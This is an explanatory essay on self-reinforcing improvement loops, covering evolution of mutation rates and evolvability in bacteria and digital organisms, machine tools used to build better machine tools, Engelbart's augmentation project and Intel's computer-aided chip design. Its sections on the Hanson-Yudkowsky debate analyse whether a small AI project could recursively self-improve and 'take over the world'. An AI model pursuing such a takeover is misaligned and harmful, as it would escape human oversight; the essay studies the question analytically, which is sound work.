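The long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) has let biologists watch mutation rates change for decades. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria grow back over about 6.6 generations. Six of the twelve populations became "hypermutators", with point mutations (changes to single DNA letters) about 100 times as frequent as in the ancestor (Lamrabet, Martin and colleagues, 2019, *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term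 Evolution Experiment*). Their mutation rates rose because mutations had disabled genes that repair DNA or clear away damaged building blocks, not because they had gained new machinery.

LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* explains with simple arithmetic how such a defect can spread. The ancestor gets about 0.0005 new point mutations per genome per generation. A hundredfold increase makes that 0.05, so most offspring still have none, and the cost is only about 1% of fitness. Repair genes keep breaking afresh, so perhaps 0.05% of the cells in a population are hypermutators at any time. Each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next highly successful mutant. Together they therefore have about a 5% chance of producing it. After 14 such takeovers, the chance that hypermutators have won at least once is

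1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

Hypermutators need to produce only one beneficial mutation that spreads. Once they make up half the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that the next such mutation will also arise in them.

Most of the hypermutable populations later lowered their rates again. The reason lies in how their fitness grew. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested a formula for fitness relative to the ancestor after *t* generations:

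*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095.

The curve has no upper limit, but it keeps getting flatter. It gives a gain of about 46% over the first 10,000 generations and 1.7% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. The measured gain from generation 40,000 to 60,000 was 5.1%, compared with a predicted 3.9%. Hypermutators gained fitness faster than the others, but far less than a hundred times faster.

Early on, a high mutation rate that lowers fitness by 1% hardly matters beside the large gains available. Once the remaining gains are themselves around 1%, a mutation that reduces this loss can compete with them. In one population, two lineages independently halved their mutation rate, which cut the loss from about 1% to 0.5%. Returning to the ancestral rate would have raised fitness only a little more, while the halved rate still supplied 50 times as many useful mutations as the ancestor's. *Divergent Evolution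 of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) reports a clear slowdown in mutation in three of the six populations and a slight one in a fourth. One of these populations returned to roughly the ancestral rate when a repeated stretch of DNA in a repair gene changed back to its original length.

The same rise and fall in mutation rates occurs faster under severe stress. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that in *E. coli* exposed to nearly lethal amounts of alcohol, hypermutation appeared repeatedly as the concentration rose, and mutation rates dropped once the cells had adapted.

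A higher mutation rate also helps only up to a point. Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, deleted repair genes to make twelve strains with mutation rates roughly 6 to 400 times normal. They exposed these strains and a normal one to five antibiotics for nine days. Resistance generally evolved faster in strains with higher rates, but the strain with the highest rate fell behind on two of the drugs.

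### A gene that mutates ten thousand times faster

Hypermutators use the first route, which is to increase mutations everywhere. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports a test of whether selection could also make the right mutations more likely. The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* has two forms, one that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid, and one that makes no cellulose. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. The researchers started every round from a single colony of one form and required the lineage to produce the other form by mutation within three or six days. They replaced each lineage that failed with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

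They ran four groups of eight lineages for up to three years. One group died out. In two others, a DNA repair gene broke and the mutation rate rose 300-fold and 350-fold across the whole genome, much as in Lenski's populations. In the fourth group, the genome-wide rate stayed normal, but one small stretch of DNA became extremely prone to mutation.

To see how this had happened, Barnett and colleagues traced the order of 548 mutations from that group. At first, mutations in many different genes caused the switches between forms. Then one regulatory gene became the main target, and mutations alternately disabled and restored it. Some restored it by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually about 30 times as often as in the ancestor. Reading a gene more often makes copying errors more likely, and a seven-letter sequence near the start of the gene began to duplicate.

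That duplication works as a switch. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters disrupt the reading of everything after them. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. The copying machinery also makes more errors on repeated sequences. The rate of such errors in the gene had tripled before there was any extra copy. One extra copy raised it another 150-fold, and with five extra copies it was more than 10,000 times the ancestral rate. Once switches of this kind became common, the share of lineages dying at each transition fell from 26% to 10%.

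Every extra copy makes further changes in the number of copies more likely, but the number did not keep growing. All the lineages that added copies went back to a single one from time to time, apparently because their populations were large enough to produce the switch without an extreme mutation rate. The researchers then made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every day. Of the 32 lineages they started, all those that switched by losing the extra copy died at the next step. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had sixteen.

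The gene makes one particular change easy because that change was needed dozens of times before. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) described the result as evolution gaining something like foresight, but it is closer to a memory. There was also a wider benefit. Of the lineages that switched from the mat form through the repeated sequence, 21% picked up another mutation, compared with 6% of those that switched in other ways. Early switching probably left more time for other improvements to spread, and some of the extra mutations increased fitness.

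Barnett and colleagues call their set-up "contrived", because they enforced the death of lineages far more strictly than nature usually does. But disease-causing bacteria face something similar when they pass from host to host and have to evade one immune system after another. Many carry repeated sequences of this kind in genes for the parts of the cell that interact with the host.

### Programs that evolve

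Biologists can follow both routes at once in Avida, a computer world where small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) evolved populations of up to 22,500 programs, each 100 instructions long, for about 30,000 generations. Programs got extra computing time for performing certain logical tasks. The environment switched between two sets of rewarded tasks, A and B, and most tasks rewarded in one environment were penalized in the other.

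At the end, the researchers made every possible one-step and two-step mutant of the most common program, more than three million in all, and counted those perfectly suited to the other environment. They kept the mutation rate fixed in these runs.

| Environment during evolution | Mutants suited to the other environment (median) |
|---|---|
| Always A | 1 |
| Changing at random about every 30 generations | 16 |
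| Switching between A and B about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switching between A and B about every 30 generations | 45,803 |

Switching every 30 generations moved the programs to places where a small change turned an A specialist into a B specialist. Random change did not have this effect because it had no pattern to store.

In other runs, Kumawat and colleagues let the mutation rate itself evolve, starting from one error per thousand instructions copied. In a constant environment, the rate fell to less than a hundredth of its starting value. When the environment switched every 30 generations, the rate stayed close to its starting value, and it nearly doubled in runs that started with a rate ten times lower. When the environment switched every three generations, the rate again fell sharply.

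The two routes helped with different problems. The researchers moved the evolved programs to a new world with 127 unfamiliar tasks. Programs from the fixed-rate runs all learned at about the same speed, so a neighbourhood full of solutions to old problems gave no advantage. In the runs with evolving rates, programs from the 30-generation environment learned about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for their original ancestor and 18 for programs from the fastest-switching environment. Giving the evolved mutation rates to the fixed-rate programs reproduced the differences. Only the general-purpose kind of evolvability, which had the greater ongoing disadvantage, carried over to new problems.

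Natural selection does not reliably find the best mutation rate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first measured which mutation rate made digital organisms adapt fastest. When they then let the rate evolve, selection failed to find that optimum on rugged fitness landscapes, where reaching a better design may require passing through worse ones.

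### Sex, repair and development

The largest changes to how evolution works happened long ago, and nobody can rerun them. The clearest case is sex, which lets offspring inherit useful mutations from both parents. Without it, lineages carrying different useful mutations compete, and usually all but one lose. Maddamsetti and Grant cite experiments in which *E. coli* engineered for constant genetic exchange and a higher mutation rate adapted faster than ordinary *E. coli*.

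Sex also weakens second-order selection, because it separates a gene from the mutations it has caused. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* gives a formula for the advantage of a gene that lowers the mutation rate:

advantage ≈ *s* × *t* × Δ*U*.

A gene that lowers the mutation rate has an advantage of about *s* × *t* × Δ*U*, where *s* is the average harm done by one mutation, *t* is the number of generations a mutation stays with the gene that affected the rate, and Δ*U* is the change in the number of mutations per genome. Suppose *s* is 0.01 and the gene prevents one mutation per thousand offspring. Without sex, a mutation this harmful lasts about 100 generations before selection removes it, so the advantage is 0.001. With sex, *t* is only about 2, so the advantage falls to 0.00002. In a sexual population with an effective size of 10,000, chance outweighs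 any advantage below about 0.00005, so selection can no longer favour the gene. Sex sped up adaptation but made it harder for selection to fine-tune the mutation rate.

DNA repair improved evolution by making mutations rarer, the opposite of what hypermutators do. A longer genome needs more accurate copying, or nearly every offspring will inherit new damage. More accurate copying allowed longer genomes, which had room for more repair genes. This self-improving loop may have been strong early in the history of life.

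The loop has since levelled off. In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. One answer, called the "drift barrier", is that as copying becomes more accurate, each further improvement prevents fewer mutations, until the benefit is too small for selection to outweigh chance. Another is that proofreading takes energy and time, which beyond some point outweigh the benefit of extra accuracy.

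Selection seems to keep mutation rates similar across animal species. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) compares rates in species whose generation times differ about a thousandfold. Nearly all fall between one and ten mutations per billion DNA letters per generation. The essay attributes this similarity to strong selection but leaves open which kind.

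Development, the process by which genes build a body, affects which mutations are useful. Richard Dawkins argued that some changes to development are "watersheds" that open up further evolution (discussed in Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*). Segmented bodies are a standard example. Once an embryo builds itself from a row of similar units, one mutation can add a unit or change several together, and selection can then turn some units into legs and others into jaws or antennae.

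The experimental evidence for development is more mixed than this example suggests. Li and colleagues describe work on fruit-fly embryos in which single mutations to control regions had large effects, but a few mutations were rarely enough to produce a new pattern. Simulation results are also mixed. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) evolved simulated gene networks that had to grow target patterns, alternating between the two targets in each of 105 pairs. Alternation raised the average fitness of populations overall, but the best fitness they reached rose for some pairs and fell for others. In some cases, a population that had evolved in the first environment was worse placed to adapt to the second than a random starting population would have been.

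Some old improvements have become hard for evolution to alter. The genetic code, which matches three-letter groups of DNA to the building blocks of proteins, has hardly changed since early in the history of life. Altering it now would change thousands of proteins at once.

### Adaptation or by-product?

Biologists disagree about whether selection has favoured evolvability for its effects, which would make it an adaptation, or whether it is a by-product of other processes. The answer affects how far evolution could improve itself, because selection can refine an adaptation step by step, while a by-product improves only as long as the processes that produce it continue.

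*Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) showed that a trend towards greater evolvability can arise as a by-product, without selection. Its simplest model places organisms on a grid where each square is a niche, or way of life. An organism's evolvability is the chance that its offspring move to a neighbouring square, and this chance drifts up and down at random. No organism has a selective advantage. After 3,000 generations, those that move easily have spread to the edges while the rest remain crowded near the centre. Average evolvability across niches has risen, although the average organism is no more evolvable than before. A biologist who sampled one species from each niche would therefore see evolvability increasing.

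In a second version, every organism has two offspring and each niche holds a limited number. Organisms that reach empty niches leave more descendants, so average evolvability does rise this time, still without any competition over who is better adapted. Simulated robots showed the same pattern.

In these models, evolvability means variety, whether or not it is useful. The increase also depends on empty niches, and Lehman and Stanley say they would expect no increase if every niche were full at the start. So this mechanism explains an increase only while life is spreading into empty niches.

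Li and colleagues take the experiment by Barnett's team as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The experiment does prove that selection between lineages can refine evolvability when someone enforces that selection. But even in this experiment, the early increases in the error rate were by-products. Each mutation that made the cell read the gene more often spread because it produced the form required at that moment, and it also raised the error rate. Lineages with the error-prone gene outlasted the others only later. How often this kind of selection between lineages occurs in nature is unknown, though the repeated sequences in disease-causing bacteria suggest that it sometimes does.

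### Closure, gain and generation time in evolution

This loop is mostly closed for producing variation but barely closed for selecting among the results. Genes encode all the machinery that copies, repairs and recombines DNA and builds bodies, so evolution's own products generate the variation. That machinery doesn't choose which mutations to keep, which depends on whether the organisms carrying them survive. Rivals, predators and parasites also evolve, making survival harder or changing what it requires, but the rule that better reproducers leave more descendants has never changed.

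The gain is harder to estimate, because the loop compounds only if one improvement in evolvability makes the next more likely. Wagner's figures measure only the increase in useful mutations, but the bacteria with the repeated sequence allow a rough count of how often one improvement led to another. Of 89 lineages that repaired the gene by changing the number of copies after the first duplication, only three did so by adding copies. Among lineages that had already added some, three out of eight added more at the next switch. The first expansion made another more likely, but a gain of three in eight is well below 1, and eight cases are very few. The copies did build up under the harsher daily regime, which suggests that the gain depends on how demanding the environment is.

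The evidence suggests that mutation rates generally settle at a stable level. Hypermutators in Lenski's experiment more often went on to lower their mutation rates than to raise them further, and the rates of animals stay within a narrow band. The feedback loop between accurate copying and longer genomes may once have had a gain above 1, as may changes in development, but nobody has measured the gain in either case.

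Changes in the ability to evolve have taken from months to hundreds of millions of years to appear. In Lenski's populations, the mutations that led to lasting hypermutability appeared between about generation 2,250 and generation 34,750, or after one to fourteen years. By the dates Hanson used, 700 million years passed between the first complex cells and sexual reproduction. For a species that reproduces as slowly as humans do, even 2,250 generations would take about 56,000 years. In such a species, sex would also separate a new mutation-rate gene from most of the mutations it caused within two or three generations.

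## What happened when tools were used to make better tools?

A workshop can improve its own tools much faster than a species can improve the way it evolves. The clearest case is the machine tool, a powered machine that cuts metal to shape. Machine tools make parts for other machines, including new machine tools, so an accurate machine tool can help build a more accurate one.

According to Roe's *English and American Tool Builders* (1916), a machinist in 1775 worked mainly with a hammer, a chisel and a file, and the lathes of the time were almost useless for cutting metal. By 1850, machinists had most of the machines that were still standard when Roe wrote. Most of the change came between about 1800 and 1840.

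James Watt worked out his improved steam engine in 1765 but struggled for ten years to build a good one at full size, because nobody could bore a round enough cylinder with the tools of the time. One cylinder, 18 inches across, was three-eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in another. Steam leaked past the piston even when he packed it with cork, oiled rags and old hats. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson had the idea of running the cutter along a heavy bar that passed through the cylinder and was supported at both ends. Two years later, Watt's partner reported that a 50-inch cylinder was nowhere off by as much as the thickness of an old shilling. Wilkinson then ordered the first engine from their works to power the bellows at his own ironworks.

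### Parts more accurate than the tools that made them

If a machine could never make parts more accurate than its own, copies of copies would get steadily worse. Toolmakers found several ways to make parts more accurate than those of the machine they used.

Henry Maudslay, a London toolmaker, used one screw to cut another with a finer thread. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. To cut a screw thread, the tool has to move the same distance along the metal at every turn, which is very hard to do by hand. In a lathe he built in about 1797, Maudslay fixed the tool to a slide and used a long "lead screw", geared to the spinning metal, to push the slide along. Changing the gears changed the spacing of the thread. His next lathe, from about 1800, had a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch. If the metal turned twice for each turn of the lead screw, the tool moved 1/30 of an inch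 in two turns and cut 60 threads to the inch.

Making a good screw therefore required another good screw. Maudslay made his first screws by pressing a curved knife at a slight angle into a turning cylinder of wood or soft metal, so that the blade drove the cylinder forward at a steady rate. He made hundreds this way and used the best as lead screws.

As *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* points out, the lathe could only transfer to the work whatever accuracy its maker had built into it. The improvement came from how Maudslay used it, which Holtzapffel describes in detail in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*. Maudslay turned the lead screw end for end, or used different parts of it, so that its faults fell in different places. He also coupled two lead screws so that the tool followed the average of their movements. If two screws have independent errors of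 the same typical size, averaging them reduces the error by a factor of √2, or about 30%.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the screws share. One brass screw, seven feet long, differed from its intended length by up to 1/16 of an inch. To make a corrected copy, Maudslay added a lever with one arm ten times as long as the other. The long arm followed a straight bar beside the lathe, and the short arm shifted the tool. Slanting the bar by 5/8 of an inch over its length moved the tool by a tenth as much, or 1/16 of an inch, spread evenly along the cut. If he misplaced the bar by a hundredth of an inch, the new screw would be wrong by only a thousandth, so a fairly crude adjustment could make a screw more accurate than the one guiding it.

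The lever helped only if Maudslay knew how large the error was, so he also depended on measurement. He and his friend Barton each made a 15-inch screw by a different method. The screws matched along their whole length, and both men considered them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined them through microscopes of the kind used to read astronomical scales and found errors of every sort. Maudslay and Barton eventually made better ones. Screws in turn improved astronomy. Roe describes one of Maudslay's, five feet long with 50 threads to the inch, used mainly to mark out the scales of astronomical and other measuring instruments.

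Flat surfaces needed a different method. A toolmaker tests whether a part is flat by laying it against a plate known to be flat, but the first such plate has to be made without one. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reprints the explanation by Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay. He took two metal plates, coated one thinly with colour and rubbed the other over it. The colour marked the high spots, which he scraped down by hand until the two plates fitted. But they would also fit if one bulged and the other was hollow, so he added a third plate and kept scraping until each one fitted both of the others.

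A little algebra shows why three plates are enough to rule this out. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the bulges in the three plates, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit if the bulge in one fills the hollow in the other, so

*a* + *b* = 0, *b* + *c* = 0 and *a* + *c* = 0.

The first two equations give *a* = *c*, and the third then gives 2*a* = 0. All three bulges must be zero.

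None of the three plates had to be flat at the start. *The testing of plane surfaces* explains that once all three are finished, any one of them can be used to make more, though they are flat only to within the limits of the colouring process. Repeating the procedure brings the plates to that limit but no further. Roe notes that Maudslay's men were already matching plates in threes, and thinks Whitworth's contribution was to finish them by scraping. The older practice was to grind the plates together with an abrasive powder, but nobody could confine the powder to the spots that needed grinding.

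Surviving figures give a rough idea of the gain in precision.

| Date | Example | Size in inches |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1774 | Error in Watt's 18-inch cylinder | 3/8 |
| By 1831 | Differences Maudslay's bench micrometer could measure | 1/1,000 |
| 1856 | Accuracy of workshop fitting, according to Whitworth | 1/10,000 |
| 1871 | Accuracy of Whitworth's workshop measuring machine | 1/40,000 |

The first figure is an error in a finished part, so it isn't quite comparable to the others. From Maudslay's death in 1831 to 1871, the precision of workshop measurement rose fortyfold, doubling about every seven and a half years. The true pace was slower if the micrometer was already old when Maudslay died.

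Part of this gain came because Whitworth had workers compare parts by touch with metal standards of known length, instead of by eye with the lines on a ruler. He said they found it easier to work to a ten-thousandth of an inch this way than to a hundredth with a ruler. The Science Museum Group's *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine* gives the 1871 figure. Whitworth also claimed to detect differences of a millionth of an inch, but the Science Museum Group's *Micrometer type mechanical comparator* reports that the National Physical Laboratory has shown he could not.

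### How improvements returned to the toolmakers

Some improvements spread when workers changed jobs. Maudslay learned much of his trade making locks for the inventor Joseph Bramah. He left to open his own shop when Bramah refused to pay him more than 30 shillings a week. Joseph Clement and Whitworth later worked for Maudslay and then opened their own shops. Maudslay had standardized the screw threads in his shop. Clement began regularly making tools for cutting standard threads, and in 1841 Whitworth proposed a national standard, which British firms had generally adopted by 1860.

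Other improvements spread through customers. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg traced this process in the United States in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry* (Bresnahan, 2019) picks out two of his ideas. One is "technological convergence", the idea that industries with very different products need many of the same operations, such as drilling, milling and grinding. The other is that toolmakers build up a shared pool of knowledge by serving all these industries.

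Rosenberg's examples run from guns to cars. Gunmakers were early users of milling machines, which shape metal with a rotating cutter, and by 1880 a quarter or more of the machines in some arms factories were milling machines. Makers of sewing machines adopted die forging, which gunmakers were already using. One of the first American bicycles was made in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in 1878. Bicycles needed ball bearings, and only grinding could make the hardened balls perfectly round and identical in size. Lathes developed for bicycle wheel hubs then proved useful for making locomotive crankpins. After 1900 the car industry became the toolmakers' largest customer and bought 25 to 30% of their output.

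A toolmaker who solved a problem for one customer could sell the solution to others and use it in his own workshop, so the feedback loop ran through a large part of the economy. Railways helped widen it. According to Rosenberg, moving machinery cost so much until about 1840 that American builders made many kinds of machines for nearby customers, and cheaper transport then let them specialize.

### What the tools did not supply

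People still had to come up with the designs. Watt had his engine in mind years before anyone could build it, and a French encyclopedia of 1772 shows a slide for holding a lathe tool, decades before Maudslay made the idea practical. Toolmaking also still took skill. A man with a file made some of the flattest surfaces in Maudslay's shop, and one of Maudslay's old workmen remembered him as "quite splendid with an 18-inch file".

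Materials came mostly from other industries. In the eighteenth century the main parts of most machines were wooden, because wood was what hand tools could shape. Ironmasters such as Wilkinson made iron cheaper by smelting it with coal instead of charcoal. Steel later changed which designs worked best. Grace's Guide explains that Whitworth had chosen his screw threads for iron and brass, and that finer threads proved stronger in steel.

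Even tools that worked very well could lack demand. Between 1800 and 1808 Maudslay built 44 machines that made pulley blocks for the Royal Navy. The machines ran successfully for two generations but had little effect on the rest of British manufacturing in that time. In 1855 Britain imported American machinery to make rifles with interchangeable parts. Whitworth had toured the United States two years earlier and thought a shortage of labour made Americans eager to use machines wherever they could.

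Having the best tools did not guarantee a lasting lead either. In 1850 Whitworth was the world's foremost toolmaker, but Americans made most of the advances over the next fifty years. Roe suspects that Whitworth's dominance was part of the reason, since other British firms followed his methods and his own subordinates lost their initiative. If good tools had been the main thing needed to make better ones, Britain's lead should have grown.

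### Engelbart's plan

People who used machine tools still had to do the thinking themselves. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, suggested using computers to help people think, including about how to build better computers. His paper, "Augmenting Human Intellect", proposed ways to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems.

Nielsen (2015), in notes for a discussion of the paper, illustrates the idea with multiplying two nine-digit numbers, which is very hard for an unaided person but easy with pencil and paper. Engelbart saw the computer as a far more advanced way to handle symbols outside the head. Nielsen also explains why Engelbart expected small changes to have large effects. Skills build on one another, so a slight improvement to a basic skill can strengthen every skill that depends on it.

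Engelbart then led a team that spent years developing such tools. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

In 2008, Hanson used this history to challenge the idea that a small AI project could suddenly outgrow everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. It begins with "Fund UberTool?", in which Hanson asks the reader to consider investing in an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improved versions to itself and go on improving them until it can undercut the firms in most industries and "take over the world". Hanson grants that groups of tools sometimes improve one another rapidly, especially when the cycle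 is short and each tool helps the next a great deal. But these bursts usually run out, and he counts at most three that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

"Engelbart as UberTool?" presents Engelbart's team as the closest real example of UberTool, although Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. He recognized very early how much computer tools could improve one another, and he had a skilled team. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argues that this is because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, and he asks why a small team of AI minds should succeed if UberTool would not.

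In 1785 Britain tried something like UberTool's secrecy on a national scale, when Parliament banned ironworkers from emigrating and banned the export of their tools, machines, models and plans. Some mechanics left anyway, and Americans began building the machines they could not buy. By 1850, Roe writes, New England was starting to export machinery and tools to England. Richter's *Technology and Knowledge Transfer in the Machine Tool Industry* shows that toolmakers in the United States and Germany also exchanged knowledge on a large scale from 1870 to 1930.

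### Why outside inputs weaken the loop

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world. In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", he argued that too little of the improvement went back into making further improvements, and he used two calculations to show how this happens.

Suppose Engelbart expects a text editor to save 20% of the work of writing, because he believes writers spend that much of it struggling with the typewriter. If they actually spend only 2%, the editor can save no more than that. The other 98% is mostly finding good ideas and good sentences, which the brain does in ways people can't observe or adjust. Inventing better computers requires the same kind of thought.

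The second calculation is about inputs from outside. A team like Engelbart's buys its chips and electricity, and gets most of its science from other people. Suppose it creates 1% of the progress it uses. If the team becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress rises by

0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Yudkowsky thought other factors would outweigh such a small advantage, since companies and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential.

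He compares the team to a pile of uranium in which only 1% of the atoms can take part in the chain reaction. If a team that did all the work itself would have a gain of *k*, a team that does a share *c* of the work has a gain of only about *c* × *k*. To keep this gain above 1, *k* would have to be more than 100 when *c* is 1%, but only more than 2 when *c* is one half.

The second calculation explains why one team can't easily pull ahead of the world, but it doesn't apply to the world as a whole, which has no outside suppliers. If everyone uses a better tool, all progress can speed up. Yudkowsky therefore needs the first calculation to explain why computers did not set off explosive progress everywhere. That calculation depends on how little computers help with the hard part of the work.

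Yudkowsky had earlier put the advantage from using a computer at 10%. Hanson asked whether he thought an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that go into making better tools count, and that an office could become 50% more productive without adding anything to the next generation of computers. He also doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

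That distinction is fair, but his 10% and 2% are guesses. Hanson's question about creating better computer tools is harder to answer. Engineers use software to design chips, and programmers use old programming tools to write new ones, so the feedback could be much greater than 2%.

Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, when many innovations have opened up new things for people to improve. Yudkowsky answered that tools had left the most important input, the mind, almost unchanged. If each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by a point, the result might have been very different. But software could not even make its other users as capable as Engelbart. Yudkowsky cites the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. The 43 people who helped design it debated it for more than a year and produced an unimpressive menu and a couple of hundred lines of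 code.

### Closure, gain and generation time in toolmaking

Machine tools did much of the metal cutting needed to make later machine tools, but little of the other work. People designed the new tools and did much of the most accurate fitting, while other industries provided the materials and the orders. Engelbart's tools helped with more of the intellectual work, but mainly by letting people record, arrange and share their thoughts.

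Nobody has measured the loop's gain, but it was probably well below 1 for tools alone. Toolmakers use their own products, so a strong loop should have made theirs one of the fastest-improving industries. *Cyclical behavior of productivity in the machine tool industry* (Duke and Brand, 1981) found that output per hour in the American industry rose by 1.1% a year from 1958 to 1980, compared with 2.8% for all manufacturing, or about 27% against 84% over the whole period. Duke and Brand partly blame weak demand and firms' habit of keeping skilled workers through slumps, so the figures are not a clean test of the loop, but they do show that ordinary business conditions could outweigh it.

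The generation time ranged from a few years to several decades. Maudslay took about three years to get from his first screw-cutting lathe to a much better one. Changing a whole factory took longer. *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) draws on a study of the Italian gunmaker Beretta, which adopted six new systems of manufacture between about 1810 and 1987. Each took around ten years to absorb and made the firm between 1.5 and 4 times as productive. The six gains multiply to nearly 500-fold. The gaps between new systems shrank from 50 and 68 years at first to 11 years at the end. But the later systems relied on time studies, statistics and computers, so this acceleration did not come from machine tools improving machine tools.

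AI also depends on outside inputs. A laboratory whose AI writes better code still needs chips, electricity and time for experiments. But better lathes replaced only some filing and fitting, and could not design new lathes. AI can do some of the thinking that Maudslay and Engelbart had to do themselves, so its share of the work can grow as it improves. If that share rose from 1% to 50%, the same improvement in AI would add fifty times as much to overall progress.

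## What happened when computers were used to design computers?

Engineers have used computers to help design better computers since the 1960s. This makes chip design a closer precedent for AI than the machine shop, because a lathe can't do any of the intellectual work of designing its successor. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, and its Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million. But the pace of improvement hardly changed. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years at both the start and the end of this period, a trend known as Moore's law.

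### From film and knives to software

A chip has many layers, and the manufacturer prints each one through a patterned mask. The Computer History Museum's *Designing Integrated Circuits* shows how technicians once made the patterns. They cut shapes by hand into a sheet of coloured film, peeled away the unwanted parts and reduced the result photographically onto a glass plate. By 1966 IBM engineers were entering their designs on graphical displays, and a computer checked the designs for errors and converted them into mask patterns, according to the museum's *1966*.

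Intel's engineers still did most of their work with pencil and paper in the 1970s. They could simulate circuits of up to a few hundred transistors, but they drew the rest by hand and passed the drawings to layout designers. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), a first-hand account, describes how someone wrote a program whenever a task became too painful to do the old way.

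| Processor | Transistors | Work that software took over |
|---|---|---|
| 80286 (1982) | 134,000 | Simulating the chip's logic from a written description |
| 80386 (1985) | 275,000 | Choosing and arranging the logic gates in most of the control circuits |
| 486 (1989) | 1.2 million | Turning the written description of the control circuits directly into a layout |
| Pentium (1993) | 3.1 million | Proving that hand-drawn circuits matched the written description |

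The written description, which engineers call register-transfer level (RTL), looks much like a computer program. It states what the chip should do at each tick of its clock without mentioning individual transistors. For the 286, engineers translated this description into circuits by hand. For the 486, a program called a logic synthesizer worked out which gates would produce the same behaviour with the fewest parts, and other programs placed the gates and wired them together.

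The gates on a chip can be arranged in far more ways than any computer could try. On the 386, Intel placed them using a method called simulated annealing. The program starts with some arrangement and keeps making random changes. It accepts every change that shortens the wires. At first it also accepts many that lengthen them, which keeps it from getting stuck in a mediocre arrangement, but it accepts fewer of these as it runs. The results convinced sceptical engineers, but the method needed a lot of computing time, which Intel had on a large IBM mainframe.

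From then on, each chip depended on the ones before it. Late in the 486 project, Intel moved its designers to desktop workstations, and the designers were keen to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines. Simulation to check the logic took more than 80% of the computing power. To get enough, Intel linked its engineers' workstations around the world, so machines in Israel could run tests for California while the engineers there slept. Nobody could check a chip with millions of transistors by hand, so Intel could not have made the Pentium without earlier computers.

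### What the engineers still did

People decided what the chip should do and wrote the description. A written description remained the starting point through all the later Pentium generations, and no program that worked from a more abstract plan replaced it. Engineers also drew by hand the circuits that move and combine numbers, where careful work still produced denser, faster circuits than software did.

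Much of the rest was persuasion and judgement. Each of Intel's design groups wanted its own special gates, so agreeing on one shared library of gates was among the most political jobs in the company. Intel's director of microprocessor development had to decide whether to stake the 486 on software written by graduate students at Berkeley. During the Pentium project, layout designers had a new editor that could handle whole components, but they kept drawing individual shapes out of habit. Some basic training and a few extra tools tripled their output within weeks.

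The semiconductor industry tried to measure the overall effect in a regular forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). According to ITRS's *Design* (2011), an average designer could complete 4,000 logic gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million in 2011, a 300-fold rise, or 31.2% a year. A typical chip for a portable device had 48.9 million gates in 2011, which would take about 41 designer-years to design at the 2011 rate and about 12,000 at the 1990 rate.

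Multiplying together the entries for each type of innovation in the list behind these figures gives the following breakdown of the 300-fold rise.

| Source of the gain, 1990–2011 | Productivity multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Reusing blocks from earlier designs | 18.5 |
| Better design and checking software | 5 |
| Using many identical processor cores | 2 |
| Engineers who could do every step themselves | 1.6 |
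| All together | about 300 |

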